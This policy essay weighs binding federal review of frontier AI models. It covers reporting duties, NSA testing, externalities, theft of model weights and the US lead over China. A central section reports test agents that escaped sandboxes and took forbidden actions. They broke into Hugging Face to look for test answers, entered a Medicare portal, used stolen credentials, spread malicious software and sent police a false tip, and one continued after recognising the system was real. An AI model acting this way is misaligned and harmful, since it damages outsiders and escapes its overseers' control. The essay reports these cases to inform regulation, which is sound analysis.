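The federal government had already tried binding early-warning rules. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on very large training runs. The Commerce Department relied on a section of the act that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to provide that information can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

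The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about a fifth of that. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

Developers above the threshold had to report:

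- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept them safe
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, including tests of its help with biological weapons and software exploits

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order did not give officials the power to delay or forbid a release. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun compelling developers to report.

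In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Companies that had crossed the threshold, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify the department every quarter. They would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 provided for voluntary testing of AI models. It made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers and gave it 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before release. The memorandum assigned classified testing for cyber threats to the NSA and for nuclear and radiological threats to the Energy Department. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute were to plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

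Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, in Order 14179, he told officials to review the measures taken under the revoked order and undo those that conflicted with his AI policy. The Commerce Department never finalized its proposed rule.

The old duty probably wouldn't have given much warning of Mythos Preview. Officials would have known about a large training run, but they couldn't have determined what the model could do from the amount of computing. They would have learned more from test results, if those had arrived in time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April, so the change between the two models could have occurred between quarterly reports.

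Order 14409 tests models by their measured cyber capability instead of the computing power used to train them, and capability is closer to the danger. But officials can apply that test only once they have access to the model, whereas a company knows how much computing it plans to use before training begins. Officials could use a computing threshold to decide which models to ask for, and then a capability test to find out which ones are dangerous.

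### Why access does not by itself require compulsion

Even if the government needs to see powerful models, it may not need a law to do so. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let CAISI test models before public release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS concluded that Order 14409 mainly extended this practice to more agencies. Görgen (2026) noted in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that CAISI had by then carried out 40 pre-release evaluations.

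Anthropic's behaviour is good evidence that voluntary access can continue during a serious dispute. The NSA used the company's model while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Parts of the NSA later lost access to Mythos 5, a successor model, but Defense One attributes this to the dispute over the June 2026 export directive. A law compelling Anthropic to share its models would not have prevented that interruption, because it began with the government's own order.

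Compulsory testing would make a difference if a developer refused a voluntary test. That developer might be a new company with no ties to Washington, or an established one racing to release before a rival. The good record of five companies is little evidence of how such a developer would behave. If it released a model as capable as Mythos Preview without safeguards, attackers would get it at once and defenders would lose their head start, however careful the other companies had been. Nobody has publicly shown that a leading American developer has refused a test, so the case for compulsion rests on how much harm a refusal could do and how quickly new developers catch up.

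How much early warning a binding rule provides would depend partly on which models it covers. Defense One reported that the White House told major developers in August that its voluntary testing would exclude open-weight models. Early warning is especially valuable for these models because no one can recall them after release. American law is also hard to enforce against a developer in China, although officials can learn from tests on American models what Chinese models may soon be able to do.

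Order 14409 also leaves a gap in timing, because review comes shortly before a model goes to outside partners. The developer may use the model internally, or thieves may steal it, long before then. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, proposed that disclosure cover any system above the capability threshold, whatever its stage of development. The 2023 duty came closer to that proposal because it applied to training.

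The early-warning argument supports a fairly light binding rule requiring developers to tell the government about a powerful model and let the government test it. It doesn't support a government veto over release, which would also require showing that officials would make better release decisions than companies do. Mythos Preview is weak evidence that they would, since Anthropic withheld the model without a government order.

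### What the NSA is able to judge

Outsiders learned a lot about Mythos Preview without access to secret information. Mozilla could see that the flaws the model found were real, and the British institute could measure the model against simulated networks. Secret information is necessary for narrower questions, such as whether a model can get into a particular military network, or whether a foreign service already knows about a flaw the model has found. The NSA is well placed to answer these questions.

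Its expertise has limits, though. Uren argued that intelligence agencies should help assess models but not run the whole process, because the risks go well beyond cybersecurity. A model could do poorly on every hacking test and still give useful advice on growing a pathogen. To judge that advice, a tester needs to know which laboratory steps are hard and which instructions would work. The 2024 memorandum addressed this by assigning different threats to different agencies. Under Order 14409, by contrast, a model counts as a covered frontier model only on the basis of its cyber capability, so a biologically dangerous model could fall outside the review.

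Secrecy also harms defenders. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called the NSA's expertise "critical" but expressed concern about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI's public tests had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Budd argued that businesses and researchers used such results to avoid unsafe products. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. That would answer the objection about expertise better than choosing one of them, because the NSA could handle classified tests while other specialists published what they safely could.

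### Offense and defense in one agency

The NSA protects military and intelligence networks and breaks into foreign ones. An unknown flaw in widely used software is useful for both jobs. If the agency tells the maker, everyone can install a patch, including the foreign target. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw for spying, but American users stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

Government efforts to keep a software flaw secret have gone badly before. The NSA built an exploit called EternalBlue around a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and the WannaCry attack used it a month later to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many users had not installed it.

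The agency has reportedly used Mythos for both jobs too. Early on, it reportedly tested the model on Microsoft software (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was testing the defenses of American military networks and examining how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Defense One. The Financial Times reported that the NSA was already using the model in offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working at the agency. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, said it was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations.

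The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to disclose such flaws. Officials from several departments, not the NSA alone, weigh the benefits of disclosure against those of secrecy. But the deliberations are mostly secret, and the charter allows exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. Officials also designed the process before one model could find thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks. *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an unsigned digest, reported that Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command, expected a debate over which of these flaws to disclose and which to keep for offensive use.

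Order 14409 sharpens the conflict by allowing the government to have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. By contrast, Microsoft, Apple and other software makers were part of the launch of Mythos Preview. If the NSA gets a model first, it can search their products for flaws before they can. Görgen objected that a model has not passed a safety review just because the NSA has studied it in secret. The government could reduce the conflict by giving software makers access at the same time, or by setting a short deadline for reporting the flaws its testers find.

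The NSA may also have an interest in what companies research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described a secret effort by the agency and compared it to a regulatory regime. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA would not say whether it had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. The agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so outsiders could not easily tell which job such a request would serve.

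## The argument that companies' own safeguards are not enough

The early-warning argument depends on secret knowledge that the government has and companies lack, but another argument for binding rules would apply even if every company understood its models perfectly. An AI developer pays the full price of its own security, but when that security fails, much of the damage falls on other people: a rival state gets a powerful model, criminals lock up a hospital's records, or a test agent breaks into a stranger's computers. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on prevention than the country would want. Economists call these costs to others externalities and use the same reasoning to justify limits on factory smoke.

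### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer faces a 10% chance each year that someone steals its best model. A theft would cost the company $200 million in lost business and everyone else $1.8 billion, for a total of $2 billion. Better security would reduce the chance of theft to 4%. That six-point reduction is worth $12 million a year to the company (6% of $200 million) but $120 million a year to the country as a whole (6% of $2 billion).

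If the better security costs $10 million a year, the company buys it without any rule. If it costs $50 million, the company turns it down, even though the country would gain far more than $50 million. At $150 million, the security costs more than it is worth to either the company or the country, and a rule requiring it would waste money. The argument therefore supports requiring safeguards only when they cost more than they are worth to the company but less than they are worth to the country, and regulators have to estimate the damage well enough to identify those safeguards.

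A law could also give the company a financial reason to buy the $50 million protection without prescribing any safeguard. The company would buy it if a theft cost the company at least $833 million, so a penalty or damages of about $633 million on top of its own loss would be enough.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that delays its next model to improve security may lose customers to one that doesn't. Each developer might accept the delay if its rivals had to accept it too, and a binding rule could require that, at least among American companies.

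### Stolen weights

To build a frontier model, a company pays for researchers, chips, electricity, data and many failed experiments. A thief who copies the model's weights gets the result for free and can train the model further to remove its refusals. A rival state would still need chips to run the model and would not automatically learn how to build the next one, and its copy would lose value as better models appeared. But for some months, that state could have the same capability as the company.

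Of the three dangers, theft fits the externality argument best. A company whose model is stolen still has its own copy. If a foreign intelligence service uses the stolen model quietly, the company may lose few customers and may never discover the theft. The harm falls mostly on the networks that the service attacks and on the American lead that both sides of the debate want to protect.

There is public evidence of espionage against AI companies, but it is incomplete. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with technology companies in China. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about its technology.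 OpenAI decided on its own that the breach was not a national-security threat, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and it did not tell the FBI.

Neither case involved the weights of a leading model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. They concluded that companies could not yet withstand a determined operation by the most capable states.

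An incident in 2026 suggests that protection remained uneven. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous for the public and restricted its release. A small group from a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the model on the day Anthropic announced that release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. A person familiar with the matter said the group was still using the model two weeks later, though not for hacking. The group could send the model requests but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access.

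The other event took place inside OpenAI, where the company's own test agents gained administrator-level control of an internal software service in late June. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, more than a week later, according to its technical report. The company said customer data was unaffected, and the service did not store model weights. But a foreign spy would want the same nine days of access to a laboratory's research network.

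### Attackers with AI tools

A developer can make misuse harder by checking who its customers are, watching for suspicious requests and closing accounts quickly. These measures cost money, and some drive away honest customers. The victims of an attack usually have no contract with the developer whose model the attacker used, so they can't demand better checks.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though it found nothing new in the methods. On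 December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The NCSC named two sources of AI for attackers, illicit resale and open models, which need different remedies. A developer can reduce illicit resale by policing its accounts, and a rule could require it to do so. But an attacker who runs an open model on a private machine has no account for the developer to close. The benefit of such a rule therefore depends on how many attackers use each source.

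The NCSC also judged that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. Opponents of new rules can fairly cite this finding: if software updates and strong login checks defeat these attacks, helping the victims may be cheaper than regulating the developers. But the finding covers past attacks, most of which exploited familiar weaknesses. Software makers can't patch flaws they don't know about, and by July 2026 AI agents had already found and used such flaws against a real company.

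### Agents that entered outside systems

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out many steps without a person directing each one. They got out of the sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They compromised parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories.

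Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The damage was limited, but Booth noted that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its public account on July 21.

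On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, the company found the compromised internal service and added restrictions. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents got online again the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations since April. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open.

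Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after noting in its written reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran within about an hour. One of these was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic attributed these incidents more to flawed test design than to the models' values, though it said Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what it wanted.

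Anthropic's search also missed a case. In August, staff found another set of runs with internet access while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic later reported that these runs contained a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The outside review helped even before METR reached any conclusions, because it made the company look again.

On August 4, Britain's government-run AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A law that sends more models to government laboratories would therefore need containment rules for those laboratories as well.

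More cases came out in September. OpenAI acknowledged dozens of further incidents, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia, and said its agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

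OpenAI had already tightened its controls when, on September 20, another agent got out of its test environment and sent questions to a public chatbot. The company took two and a half hours to stop it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. The number alone doesn't measure the harm, since a trivial breach of a test's limits could count as an incident.

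Anthropic's next report, on October 9, covered milder behaviour that still reached the police and the federal government. A test model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it. Another test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, but the department processed none of them. Anthropic said these incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

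### How long disclosure took

The table gives the dates published by the companies and the authorities involved, all in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By September 10 | September 10 | Late September |
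| Claude models in three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| False murder tip from a Claude model | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |
| Visa applications from a Claude model | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |

Where both dates are known, the companies usually took much longer to discover an incident than to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip and another nine to tell the police. It told the organisations in the July cases within three days of finding the intrusions, but the earliest had occurred about three months earlier. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

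A rule that required notice within, say, three days of discovery would have brought the notice about a week sooner in Philadelphia and no sooner in the July cases. To shorten the longer delay, which came before discovery, a rule would have to require companies to monitor their agents while tests are running. Monitoring costs more than sending a notice, so if the externality argument is right, companies will spend too little on it.

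The Australian dates also call OpenAI's candour into question. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Twelve weeks passed before OpenAI told the responsible agency, and nearly two more weeks before the public heard. The government may have caused some of the later delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported delays in Canberra, citing emails and texts. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, went further and accused the company of deliberately keeping quiet in another case.

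### What officials and lawmakers concluded

The Super Intelligence Force warned against "delayed notification" on October 9, the day Anthropic published its report. Its full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), called reporting "a critical national security obligation" and the process "not optional". The leaders also demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and compensate the organisations and any Americans affected through "remediation services".

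*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But the statement cited no statute, defined no incident and set no deadline or penalty. It referred to the White House accord, which Stan noted Trump has called "morally binding". The officials had accepted the main conclusion of the externality argument, that companies should not get to choose whether to report.

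Members of Congress drew a similar conclusion earlier. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack in support of a case they were already making. Their draft was dated July 13, before the attack was public, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In August, other lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

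On September 16, twenty advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the Senate. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), asked for mandatory standards and independent audits. The groups argued that voluntary transparency extends "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also inferred from the summer's incidents that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential" risks. Intrusions with limited damage can't establish that, but the companies' own reports directly support the weaker claim that companies failed to contain agents whose actions harmed outsiders. Later that month, news of the mass investigations prompted new calls for government action, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026).

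### What already pushes companies to act

Opponents of new rules can point out that the public knows about most of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic examined its records without a legal order and published embarrassing details, and OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Both companies also restricted their own work. OpenAI tightened its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", stopped training for two weeks in late July and stopped again in September. Anthropic turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

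This record shows that companies don't ignore harm to others. But outsiders can't count the incidents a company has missed or kept to itself. OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole affair secret, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI explained it. In September the research firm Transluce said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, and OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about it. The September escape also showed that OpenAI's first round of repairs had not been enough, even though the company had strong reasons to get them right.

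Some of the missing safeguards were inexpensive. Anthropic wrote that checking the internet connections before its tests, or reading the logs as the tests ran, could have revealed the problem sooner. In the worked illustration, a company buys inexpensive protection without a rule because the company itself benefits, so Anthropic's failure looks more like an oversight than a decision to let others bear the harm. A large fine does little about a danger that a company hasn't noticed, whereas an inspection or a required checklist might catch it.

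Liability, insurance and customers can also make weak security expensive. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations using AI agents that the Anthropic incidents could affect when they must report a breach and what they would have to prove in later legal proceedings. Insurers that cover such claims have reason to ask for better monitoring, and large customers such as the federal government can ask for it too. Tucker reported that in August technology companies were offering the White House ideas for safety measures to keep their federal contracts.

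Liability works best when a victim knows about the harm, can trace it to a company and can put a price on it. Two of the organisations that Claude models entered didn't know until Anthropic told them, so they could not have sued before then. Philadelphia's police department could show little financial loss. The theft of a frontier model by a foreign state could cause more damage than a company could pay for, and courts have no obvious way to compensate a country for losing a military advantage. Insurers also struggle to price a rare disaster with no history of claims. Liability therefore deals fairly well with detectable harms that cause moderate losses, but the case for rules is stronger for theft and for incidents that victims can't detect.

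### Models outside American law

Rules on American developers can't control foreign open-weight models. The NCSC found that attackers already use cheap open models, and a strict American rule on customer checks might push more of them toward these models. American companies would bear the cost of the rule while many of the attacks continued. The rule could keep only the most capable tools out of attackers' hands, so its protection would depend on how far foreign models lagged behind American ones.

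The objection is much weaker against rules on theft and loss of control. An American company's AI agents can break into a hospital's network regardless of which models China releases, and a rule on testing could reduce that danger directly. A rule on guarding model weights also serves the aim that opponents of regulation put first, which is to protect the American lead over China. If the United States has a lead worth protecting, the theft of its best model would reduce it.

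## The argument that rules would cost the lead over China

Opponents of binding rules also want to protect the American lead over China, but they think the rules would threaten it. They argue that the country with the best AI will have the stronger economy and military. The United States is ahead, but only by months. A mandatory review would delay new American models while Chinese developers kept working. If China then took the lead, it could use its better models to build the next generation faster, and the United States might never catch up. So a law meant to improve security could weaken it, even if officials ran it well.

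President Trump made this argument briefly in May 2026, when he called off the signing of the draft order. The draft placed no duty on companies, but he worried that it "could have been a blocker," The Washington Times (2026) reported. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force told Curi in October that "we need to win" and that Trump did not want the group to hold up innovation. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, David Sacks said that AI could change the global balance of power and that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading power.

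Industry groups have used the same argument against state laws. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in November 2025 that New York's AI safety bill would slow American progress and help China win. Semafor reported that technology companies also feared new rules would burden them while supply shortages and slow energy projects were already holding them back.

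Few people on either side doubt that AI capability brings military power, and the NSA's use of Mythos supports this. The harder questions are how long the American lead is, how much of it a review would use up, and whether the United States could regain it.

### How far Chinese models trail

Researchers usually express the gap in time. They take a model's score on a set of tests, look for the first leading model that did as well, and count the days between the two.

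*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model came out. The measured gap can therefore change by a month without any change in the models.

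The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI picked its tests before it saw any results, and some were not public. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones.

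CAISI combined its results with a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that the Chinese model would solve half the time, the American model should succeed about 93% of the time.

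The gap between the models varies widely by subject, which an average like this doesn't show. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on graduate-level science questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, but on difficult hacking puzzles they scored 71% and an estimated 32%, respectively.

Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July showed how misleading a single strong result can be. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing the visible parts of websites. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It also never gained the ability to run any code on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models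 did so in about 20. UK AISI and CAISI ran few tests and called the results preliminary. A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous, since Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

Cyber capability has spread quickly since then. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a cyber gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

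Two other estimates put the lag in general ability at about four months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. In the table, the lags for GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model that CAISI (2026) assessed in July, are based on the release dates of the American models it matched.

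| Source | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 estimate | Leading open-weight models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
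| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This approximates a comparison between China and the United States only because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The figures also leave out models that companies keep private. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could be true in either country. Still, estimates of the lead from a government laboratory, two research groups and independent analysts all fall between about three and eight months, so opponents of regulation are right that it is short.

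### Whether a lost lead is lost for good

The evidence that a lost lead would be permanent is much weaker. American companies have been ahead for years, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of them. The American lead hasn't grown out of reach, so a Chinese lead might not either. Mozilla concluded that the gap between open and closed models "resets every release cycle".

The United States also has an advantage in computing power, which a review would not reduce. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With about seven times as much new capacity, the United States has a good chance of recovering from a delay of a few weeks.

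The best counterargument is that the past may be a poor guide. If AI models take over most AI research, a country that reaches that point a few months early could make several rounds of improvements before its rival began. A short delay would then matter far more than it does today. Nobody has yet observed such a runaway lead, so the claim rests on forecasts. The same forecasts strengthen the case for oversight, because a company in that position would be building very powerful systems with little time to check them.

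### How many days a review would cost

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on:

lead lost per year = releases per year × days of review × share of the review during which development stops.

Suppose a leading developer releases four models a year and the reviews don't overlap. The table gives the days of lead lost each year.

| Length of each review | Development continues | Development stops for a tenth of the time | Development stops completely |
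|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 12 | 120 |
| 90 days | 0 | 36 | 360 |

Losing 120 days a year would erase a 93-day lead in a little over nine months and an eight-month lead in about two years. If development stopped completely during 90-day reviews, the developer would hardly work at all. But even these reviews would cause no loss by this measure if work continued throughout. The argument therefore depends on whether a review delays development or only release.

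A review before release mostly delays the release itself, because the developer can train its next model and use the finished one in its own research while officials test it. Order 14409 doesn't call on developers to stop this work. The order's review period was cut from 90 days to 30, which CSIS thought was probably a compromise with officials who feared losing the American lead over China. By the formula, the cut protects that lead only if development stops for at least part of the review.

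Some slowdown is still likely. Engineers can't work on the next model while they are answering officials' questions. A company that sells a model later has less money for chips, and it learns later how customers use the model. If testers demand changes, the same staff may have to make them. Together these effects could easily add up to the tenth in the middle column, though no one has published a measurement of the slowdown from existing reviews.

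A delay in release also means that American businesses get better tools later, and Chinese companies may win some of their foreign customers. On the other hand, Chinese developers may learn from American models once they are released. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on distillation, a review that keeps an American model off the market slows them down too.

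### What Anthropic's delay suggests

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a training delay and called for new guardrails on AI (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

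The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI development, produced a much smaller estimate. In the group's model, the six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect was small because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low.

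If the same percentage applied to four 30-day reviews a year, the loss would be six to nine days. That is a rough guess at best, because the estimate covers a delay to one training run, not a government review or the revenue a company loses by selling a model late. It forecasts when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but not who will be ahead when they do. It also doesn't show what happens when a binding rule slows every American developer at once. When Anthropic waits alone, OpenAI and Google can keep the country ahead, which also helps explain how six weeks can matter a great deal to Anthropic and very little to the United States.

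Other kinds of rule would cause longer delays. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated that if companies applied this to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Even a 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. A two-week limit on internal use could therefore slow progress more than a six-week delay to a training run. Lawmakers who worry about the lead should look first at what a rule lets companies do with their models internally.

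### What the lead is worth

Supporters of rules answer that a lead is worth less if China can steal it. In the earlier illustration, which used invented figures, better security cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. If the lead were 180 days and a theft would erase all of it, that improvement would save an average of about 11 days of lead a year. A security rule that delayed development by less than that would protect the lead on balance, while a longer delay would reduce it. This argument supports only security rules, not, for example, reviews of a finished model's hacking skills, which don't prevent theft.

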